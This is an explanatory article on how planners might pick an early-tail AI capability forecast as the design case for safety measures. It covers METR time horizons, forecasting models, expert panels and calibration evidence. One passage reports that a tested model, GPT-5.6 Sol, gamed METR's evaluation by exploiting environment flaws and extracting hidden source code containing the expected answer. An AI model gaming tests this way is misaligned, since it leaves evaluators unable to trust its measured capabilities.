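# Choosing which upper-tail AI capability forecast to plan safety measures against

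## What it means to plan against an upper-tail forecast

Planning against an upper-tail forecast means preparing safety measures for faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI) than forecasters think most likely. The upper tail is the unlikely, high-capability end of a forecast. Engineers similarly build sea walls for higher water than they expect in an ordinary year.

AI safety measures need to be planned ahead because a capability may arrive before the safeguard against it is ready. A safeguard takes months or years to build, because people have to design it, test it, find staff for it and sometimes pass a law. The time from the decision to build it until it works is its lead time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the problem as an inequality, τ(AI) < τ(response), where τ(AI) is the typical interval between important capability changes reaching deployment and τ(response)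 is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. Protection may still be adequate when the inequality holds, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a developer may hold the model back. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety and governance measures falling behind capabilities, and judges that the lag is arguably already a problem.

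OpenAI's safety framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, which a model can reach by, for example, finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, an upcoming model, and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and that it restarted a large one on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Making its research environments more secure took substantial engineering work and, by OpenAI's own account, brought great cost and delay. A ministry or hospital network that has to defend itself against another organization's model can't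 slow that model's development as OpenAI did with its own, so it has to start preparing earlier.

### Two forms of the same forecast

A capability forecast is an estimate of either how capable AI will be by a given date or when it will reach a given level of capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of both the level AI will reach by a given date and the date it will reach a given level. The forecasts come from a survey in April and May 2026 and concern the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. The median expert forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the time horizon would reach eight hours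 in 2030 or earlier, while the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record on past forecasting questions) gave the same chance for 2028 or earlier. The highest measured time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, METR added a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the gain the experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks.

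The two forms carry the same information. Let C(t) be the highest level that any AI system has reached by date t, and let T(c) be the first date on which a system reaches level c. A record of this kind never falls: once some system has reached c, C stays at c or above. "AI has reached level c by date t" and "level c arrives on date t or earlier" therefore describe one event, which can have only one probability:

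P(C(t) ≥ c) = P(T(c) ≤ t)

When both sides equal 5%, c is the 95th percentile of the levels forecast for date t, because the forecast puts only 5% of the probability at c or higher. Likewise, t is the 5th percentile of the arrival dates forecast for level c, because there is a 5% probability that c arrives by then. The upper tail of the level forecast is therefore the early tail of the date forecast, so a planner who worries about surprisingly capable AI in 2028 is worrying about a capability that arrives surprisingly early.

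Forecasters can give inconsistent answers when asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year and for the year that matches a given probability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose answers differed hugely between the two questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the effect of framing at ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. Language models drafted most of that report, which was written for RAND, and the researchers directed and checked the text. A planner who has only one form of a forecast would do well to ask the same forecasters for the other and check whether the two agree.

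### A running example

The figures below are invented and describe no real forecast. As of December 2026, forecasters have given these probabilities for the arrival of a certain dangerous capability:

| Date (invented example) | Chance that the capability has arrived by then | Position of the dangerous level in the level forecast for that date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 5% | 95th percentile |
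| June 2028 | 10% | 90th percentile |
| December 2029 | 25% | 75th percentile |
| December 2032 | 50% | 50th percentile (median) |

The middle column gives the date form of the forecast and the right-hand column gives the level form. The dangerous level would be an extreme result in December 2027 but an ordinary one five years later.

Real forecasts often have fewer points and come with conditions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Neither point is far out in the tail. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, using a different and demanding definition of AGI, gave a 25% chance by 2039 and 50% by 2050, on the condition that most of the panel comes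 to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert thought this condition was 80% likely to be met. Multiplying gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, so a planner who treated 2050 as the date with even odds would be misreading the forecast.

### The terms of the choice

The design case is the forecast or scenario that a planner builds a safety measure to withstand. For a sea wall, it might be one metre of sea-level rise. In the invented example, it is one of the dates in the table, or a date between them.

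The exceedance probability is the chance that the outcome is more extreme than the design case. For the wall, this is the chance that the sea rises by more than a metre. For an AI safeguard, it is the chance that the capability arrives before the safeguard is ready. In the invented example, that chance is 10% if the planner has the safeguard working in June 2028.

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a stakeholder says is acceptable, ideally as a probability of a stated harm over a stated period. A town that will accept one chance in a hundred of a flood over the next thirty years has stated its tolerance in full. AI developers have been much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no developer that expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. Tolerance also depends on what people stand to lose. Hinkel, Church and colleagues, in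 *Meeting User Needs for Sea Level Rise Information*, observe that people on densely settled coasts generally want protection even against unlikely extremes, and that tolerance is lowest for long-lived critical installations such as nuclear power plants. (Their own term is "uncertainty tolerance", the level of uncertainty that a user is willing to accept.)

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in twenty of the days when she gives a 5% chance of rain. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can yet run this check on forecasts of AGI, because the event has not happened and will happen only once. They add that a forecaster with a good record on short-term, well-specified questions may still do badly on long-term, vague ones. The 5% in the first row of the table therefore hasn't been tested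 against outcomes the way the weather forecaster's 5% has.

Hinkel and colleagues define shallow uncertainty as a situation where a single unambiguous probability distribution applies, as with the roll of a fair die. Under deep uncertainty, the parties cannot agree on one distribution or on how to derive it. The arrival of advanced AI looks much more like a case of deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. The invented table treats the uncertainty as shallow, which makes the arithmetic possible. Planners who do not trust any such table can work from a high-end scenario, a severe but plausible case built from evidence and assumptions without an exact probability, or they can compare plans across many scenarios without weighting them.

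### Why the median is a poor design case

Planning for the median, which forecasters usually present first, leaves a 50% chance of being unprepared (the exceedance probability). In the invented example, this plan means having a safeguard that works from December 2032.

A planner who works to the median also accepts, perhaps without noticing, that the delay could be long. The forecast gives a 50% chance that the capability arrives before December 2032, a 25% chance that it arrives before December 2029, and a 10% chance that it arrives before June 2028. If the capability arrives before the safeguard, there is therefore an even chance that it arrives at least three years earlier and a one in five chance that it arrives at least four and a half years earlier.

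In this example, finishing earlier reduces the risk at a fairly steady rate, so the table gives no reason to stop at the median. Moving completion from December 2032 to December 2029 lowers the exceedance probability from 50% to 25%, a little over eight percentage points per year. Moving it to June 2028 lowers the probability to 10%, and moving it to December 2027 lowers it to 5%, both at a rate of ten points per year.

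The median is the right figure for a planner who loses as much from each year of being early as from each year of being late. Sarma and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities lack this symmetry and advise that security and safety policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, though they also list real costs of preparing too much. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) give another reason not to plan on the most likely outcome, which is that the expected threat can take an unexpected form. Pandemic influenza headed the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting preparations did not anticipate the transmission by people without symptoms that defined COVID-19. Planning for an earlier date would not have fixed this, so a design case has to describe the form of the threat as well as its timing.

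### Three planners with one forecast

Two planners can accept the same forecast and still reasonably choose different design cases, because they build different things and answer to different people. Three kinds of planner matter most here.

A developer designs safeguards for its own models, such as protection against theft, limits on misuse and controls on the environments where it trains and tests them. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, a signatory sets out tiers of risk and the mitigations it would need at each tier. It also estimates, with justification, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. This comes close to requiring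 a design case, which is the point in the range by which the mitigations should be ready, but the measure that covers these estimates does not name that point. The Code also does not set the risk tolerance from which a developer might derive it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must do so before a release decision comes up.

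A government has to plan its response to models that it did not build and may never have inspected. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect it, and a designated agency needs the legal power to have the machines shut down. Governments need to work out these arrangements well before a model crosses the threshold. In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 government capabilities against a set of crisis scenarios. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could not field the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. They treat these ratings as tentative, since they made them themselves, with at most two per capability. The finding fits a weakness they describe in Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, which leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a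 safeguard takes three years to build, a government relying on that assessment would start at least a year too late.

Research funders design a portfolio of programmes that take years to mature. Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many such investments would not mature in time to be useful. In the invented example, work that produces results in December 2032 has an even chance of coming before the capability. Those odds would be too low for a developer's only safeguard, but they can be reasonable for a funder who also backs faster projects. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* likewise holds that taking uncertainty about dates seriously matters even more for a joint portfolio of work than for one person's choices. A funder may therefore plan against several design cases at once, whereas a developer with a single model to secure needs one date.

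Whoever the planner is, the choice of a design case follows roughly the same order:

1. Find out how forecasters produced the early tail, and how well tails of that kind have held up.
2. Obtain a stated risk tolerance from the people affected and turn it into a largest acceptable exceedance probability.
3. Weigh the costs of preparing too early against those of preparing too late, and settle on a percentile.
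4. Decide how much of the total effort should go to early-arrival scenarios.
5. Where nobody trusts the probabilities, set a high-end scenario from the evidence or compare plans across scenarios.
6. Check the resulting date against the lead time, add a safety margin, and agree on signposts, the observable developments that will be a reason to revise the plan.

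## How AI forecasts produce their upper tails

Forecasters reach a figure such as "5% by December 2027" by extending a measured trend, modeling the causes of AI progress, or combining many people's answers. Each method accounts for some uncertainties and leaves out others, so 5% in one forecast may not mean the same as 5% in another.

### Extending a measured trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known trend in AI forecasting, METR's time horizon for software tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to attempt it and averaging their successful times. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is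 the task length at which this curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

A forecaster who expects the trend to continue needs only a starting value H₀ and a doubling time D. The time horizon t days later is then

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

The difficulty is that D depends on how far back the forecaster looks. In January 2026 METR (2026) published doubling times of 196.5 days for the trend since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. (METR corrected an error in its measurements that March, so these figures are slightly out of date.)

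Projecting from a real starting value shows how much the choice matters. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours". The end of 2027 is 640 days after the end of that month. The last column below gives the date when each projection reaches 160 hours, or four full-time working weeks.

| Trend period | Doubling time | Doublings in 640 days | Time horizon at the end of 2027 | Date on which it reaches 160 hours |
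|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.3 | about 150 hours | January 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 4.9 | about 475 hours | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 7.2 | about 2,400 hours | January 2027 |

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a prediction. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used, so the starting value is at the limit of what METR could reliably measure, and every projected value is far above that limit.

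Depending on the trend period chosen, the highest projection is about 16 times the lowest. METR's published interval for the starting value runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5. The doubling time also has a sampling error. For the trend since 2023, METR's interval of 107 to 161 days makes a fourfold difference over 640 days. If the two errors are independent, they combine to a factor of roughly ten, which is still less than the effect of choosing a different trend period. Over periods shorter than about 14 months, the error in the starting value is larger than the gap between the fastest and slowest trends, because the error stays the same while the gap grows.

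METR's intervals also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the kind of task used. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and test runs, which shows only how much the result would vary with a different draw of similar tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Together with smaller changes, this shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take a person eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

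Cheating by the tested models adds another uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

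A forecaster who knows about the competing trends still has to decide how much weight to give each. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes doing this in January 2026, when she forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. She started from Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours, and calculated that the long-run trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent growth might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.5 came out 402 days before the end of 2026, and 40 hours is three doublings from five, so her 80th percentile corresponds to a doubling time of 134 days. The trend that METR published two weeks later, with a doubling time of 88.6 days, would have given about 116 hours. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative.

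### What a trend leaves out

A trend fitted to past data can't include a change of pace that has only just begun. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own development work, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders can hardly check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the report before it came out.

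A rival explanation is that spending and other inputs have grown faster. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which this growth appears to account for much of the acceleration. The cause matters for the early tail because better models could speed up the work further if AI itself is causing the acceleration, whereas a faster pace caused by spending lasts only as long as companies can keep increasing their budgets.

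Naam argues that the time horizon overstates what AI can do in practice. He calculates from data released by OpenAI and Google about their internal work that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. METR accepts part of this criticism. Its tasks are well specified and a computer can score them, which METR says is not true of most jobs. Planners should still be careful about applying Naam's discount to every danger. A program can also check whether a break-in to a computer system has succeeded, so an attacker's task may resemble METR's tests more closely than a researcher's daily work does.

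A forecast also depends on the field in which the trend is measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these fields but very different time horizons, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A software trend therefore can't be used to predict when AI will reach a biological capability.

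In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

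### Modelling the causes of progress

A structural model replaces the single doubling time with assumptions about what drives progress. Sarma and colleagues describe one that Tom Davidson published in 2023, in which AI systems take over part of AI research, which speeds up progress and leads to systems that take over more of the research. The modeller gives a range for each uncertain quantity, such as how readily AI can replace human researchers, and combining these ranges produces a spread of outcomes.

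The AI Futures Project uses a model of this kind to forecast an "Automated Coder". An AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

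Some of the shift came from new data, including METR's larger task set and its measurements of newer models, and the rest came from judgement. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady four months per doubling, that change alone removes about 1.6 doublings and brings the milestone forward by about six months.

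The early tail of a structural model comes from cases where several inputs turn out fast at once, so its size depends heavily on whether the inputs are linked. Suppose a very early arrival requires two conditions, each with a 10% chance. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they always occur together. A modeller who treats linked inputs as independent will make the early tail too thin, even if the range for each input is right.

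Varying a model's inputs doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model or the earlier Cotra model it builds on. Kokotajlo and Lifland worked on the same project with the same data, but their medians differ by two years, which shows how much a forecaster's judgement can also change the result.

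An AI Futures forecast is not independent of METR's trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". If a METR extrapolation and an AI Futures forecast agree on an early date, both rest largely on the same evidence.

### Asking a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts and superforecasters for probabilities and reports the median answer. Respondents use their own judgement, which may draw on the trends and models above. The spread comes from both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents.

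A planner who sees only the median forecast misses much of the disagreement among experts. Sarma and colleagues cite one of the Institute's 2025 surveys, in which experts estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous math problems) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

The invented example can show what this does to the early tail. Suppose that the probabilities in the running example come from five forecasters, A to E, whose answers are also invented:

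| Chance of arrival by (invented) | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 15% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| June 2028 | 28% | 14% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| December 2029 | 60% | 35% | 18% | 8% | 4% | 18% | 25% |
| December 2032 | 90% | 70% | 48% | 27% | 15% | 48% | 50% |

The last column matches the running example. The planner's choice between the median answer and the average hardly matters for December 2032, but for December 2027 the average is two and a half times the median.

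Statisticians call the averaging of whole distributions linear pooling. For n forecasters, the pooled probability of arrival by date t is

P(t) = [P₁(t) + P₂(t) + … + Pₙ(t)] / n

Averaging forecasters' distributions with equal weights treats each forecaster as equally likely to have the right distribution. The variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates, so the pooled distribution gets wider as the forecasters disagree more.

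Averaging the forecasters' median dates differs from pooling their probabilities because it uses only one date from each forecaster. Forecaster A could raise her probability for December 2027 from 15% to 25% without moving her median, which lies between June 2028 and December 2029. This would raise the pooled probability for December 2027 from 5% to 7% but leave the average of the medians unchanged.

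Pooling makes the tail sensitive to individual members. A alone contributes three of the five percentage points for December 2027, and without her the pooled figure would be 2.5%. She may know something the others don't, or she may have answered carelessly. A planner can't tell which from the pooled figure, so it is worth asking the organisers for the individual answers and the reasons behind the earliest ones.

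Panel forecasts also reflect their members' biases. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. They also cite a small set of predictions suggesting that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they make the forecast.

### Open platforms

Metaculus collects forecasts from many users, scores them for accuracy and combines them into a community prediction. The spread again mixes each forecaster's uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters, but here the participants select themselves. They can revise their forecasts at any time, so the community prediction can reflect a new model sooner than an annual survey can. Sarma and colleagues report that the community's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has a good record on resolved questions, but its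 AGI forecasts have not yet been tested in this way.

On platforms where people bet real money, a bet on a distant event such as AGI ties up the money until the question resolves. This discourages trading, and when there are few traders, a wealthy participant can move the price. That person may own shares in AI companies and have an interest in what the forecast shows.

A platform must also settle every question by criteria that people can check, so its target is usually narrower than AGI in the broad sense and therefore easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

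### How the definition moves the date

The forecasts mentioned so far concern different milestones. The last two rows of the table below come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss.

| Forecast | Milestone | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | | mid-2030 |
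| Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's criteria | 2029 | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI by a demanding definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | | 2116 |

Metaculus's 25% date for AGI is four years earlier than its 50% date and ten years earlier than the Institute's 25% date. Different definitions don't account for all of the ten-year gap, because the forecasts also came from different people and the Institute's figures are conditional.

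The 2023 survey gives a cleaner comparison because the same survey of AI researchers produced both answers. The median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But their definition of high-level machine intelligence shifts. In one place they define it as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

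The more serious problem for a planner is that the milestone that matters may not be among these. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion before it counts as AGI under any definition. They also distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it comes into wide use and when it changes society. A safeguard against theft of the model has to be ready by the time the capability first exists, while a programme for displaced workers can wait for signs of social change. Someone designing a safeguard should therefore ask forecasters about the specific capability it is meant to withstand, and say whether they mean its first existence or its release.

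## How well the tails of AI forecasts have held up

A planner who finishes a safeguard by the 5% date assumes that events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. The direct way to check is to gather many forecasts of the same kind, wait for the outcomes, and count how often they fell in the stated tail.

### What it takes to check a 5% tail

If forecasters state a 95th percentile on each of n independent questions and the true exceedance rate is 5%, the probability that no outcome exceeds its stated percentile is 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so a planner needs 59 resolved forecasts with no exceedances to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. With one exceedance, she needs 93. For 99th percentiles, she needs 299 forecasts with no exceedances to be equally confident that the true rate is below 1%.

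It can take fewer forecasts to show that a tail is too thin. If a 5% tail is right, 20 forecasts should produce one exceedance on average, and four or more would occur only about 1.6% of the time. A planner who saw four would have good reason to distrust the tail. But 20 forecasts often fail to expose a bad one:

| True exceedance rate | Chance of no exceedance in 20 forecasts | Chance of four or more in 20 |
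|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 13% |
| 20% | 1% | 59% |

If the true rate is 10%, twice what the forecasters claim, a planner has only a 13% chance of seeing four or more exceedances and is almost as likely to see none.

One advantage of date forecasts is that the early tail resolves first. In the invented example, the planner will know in December 2027 whether the event with a 5% chance has happened, years before she can judge the median. That will still give her only one of the 59 outcomes she needs.

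Average accuracy scores can't replace this count. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is 10% and a forecaster says 5%, her expected score is worse by (0.10 − 0.05)², or 0.0025. That difference is easy to miss, but a planner who relies on her forecast faces twice the risk he expects.

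The early record of AI forecasting consists mostly of overall accuracy scores, which do not measure how often events given a 5% chance happened. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes a tournament that Metaculus and the AI Index ran from December 2018 to December 2019, with 2,700 predictions on 100 questions. The average Brier score was 0.146, clearly better than guessing, although many questions had not yet resolved. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours scenario planning, cites a less favourable analysis of another Metaculus tournament on AI, in which the forecasts only narrowly beat chance. Other analysts rated Metaculus more highly on a different set of questions but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most.

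### Why AI supplies so few tests

Resolved AI questions are scarce, and they also tend to go wrong together. A better language model raises scores in mathematics, coding and reading at the same time, so a forecaster who underestimates it will miss on all three. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, then n questions reveal roughly as much about the exceedance rate as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

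independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 59 questions are worth fewer than five independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help, because the value can never rise above 1/ρ, which here is five.

Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, also tend to stop separating the models before they can provide a long record, and forecasts about them then tell us little. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. When researchers introduced the test in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models have since scored in the high 80s.

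The scale used to measure AI capability can change between when a forecast is made and when it is resolved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that a new task set lowered the time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, but for another by only 35%. A forecast could be wrong by that much even if the forecaster judged the models correctly.

Measurements are often least precise in the upper tail, where planners need them most. In January 2026, Cotra put her 20th and 80th percentiles for the year's longest 50% time horizon at 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains both of her percentiles, so the estimate can't show whether the outcome fell below, inside or above her range.

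Judging calibration is harder still for AGI, since no forecast of it has resolved and skill on short-term questions may not carry over. Past predictions were mostly informal and vague, and nobody tracked them systematically. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 of them, in which experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from earlier predictions that had failed. They add that the people who know AI (AI researchers) are usually not the people skilled at forecasting (superforecasters). There is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group.

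Sarma and colleagues also point out that forecasts change what they predict. An optimistic forecast attracts money and talent, which can speed up development, while a pessimistic one can reduce investment. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval, became a target that chip companies planned around, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of dangerous capabilities can have the opposite effect. If it persuades a developer to slow down, the danger arrives later than predicted and the forecast looks wrong, even if it was reasonable at the time.

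Some forecasters deal with this by attaching conditions. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would match the best human programmers, assuming that no government or company deliberately slowed progress. If a company deliberately slowed down and the forecast date passed without such a system, Lifland and Jurkovic could reasonably argue that their condition hadn't been met, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the forecast was also wrong.

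### What the 2022 tournament got wrong

The most useful test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews the 38 of its 172 questions that had resolved. For four AI results, it gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

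| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Only the superforecasters' figure for the Olympiad is below 5%. A planner who had prepared for their 5% date would have been caught unprepared, whereas the experts' 5% date would have been early enough. The MATH and MMLU results also surprised the superforecasters, who had given each a probability between 5% and 10%.

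One exceedance in four questions is weak evidence on its own, since a correct 5% tail would produce at least one about 19% of the time. The four results together are stronger evidence. If each figure is the chance of a result at least that good, and the questions were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a joint probability of about three in 100,000. The questions were clearly not independent, but even if they were as closely linked as the figures allow, the joint probability would be 2.3%, the smallest of the four figures. That still suggests the superforecasters' expectations were too low, though we can't tell from these four questions whether the error was in the tails or in the whole distribution.

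The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million, respectively. Both outcomes were far from the medians, but without the forecasters' outer percentiles, we can't tell whether they fell outside a stated tail. They still count against the idea that forecasters always underestimate technological progress.

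Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On AI, however, the experts gave the four observed results a mean probability of 24.6%, while the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. A planner who chose between the groups by overall accuracy would have missed this difference.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not clearly beat the rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the success of simple rules partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Such questions do little to test the tail of a forecast, because a forecaster who gave an event 5% and one who gave it 0.5% both score well if it doesn't happen.

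### Forecasts made since 2025

Later AI forecasts have mostly given medians, which don't directly test the tails. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right for RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, and for FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems. It was fairly close for OSWorld (using a computer) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults). The large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch's reviewer suspects that many respondents ignored the existing trend and expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores. A miss of this kind should worry planners because cyber capabilities are among those they most need to anticipate when designing safeguards.

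The Forecasting Research Institute's regular expert panel made a similar error on hard programming problems. When the panel was surveyed in November and December 2025, its median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, five years earlier than the median forecast.

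This result is less dramatic because the test was small. A reader commenting on the results noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers, compared with about two for the median forecast. Five correct answers out of 15 are consistent with an underlying success rate of anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The question also asked for the best score by any model, so one lucky run could raise the record and later, worse runs couldn't lower it. The published comparison is again with the median, so it doesn't show how many panelists had placed 33% above their own 95th percentile.

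The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon provide even less of a test. For the end of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute obtained a median forecast of three hours from the general public and higher medians from experts and superforecasters. The 3 hours 6 minutes that METR added in May 2026 had just passed the public's median but not the other two, and no outcome had gone beyond a stated tail.

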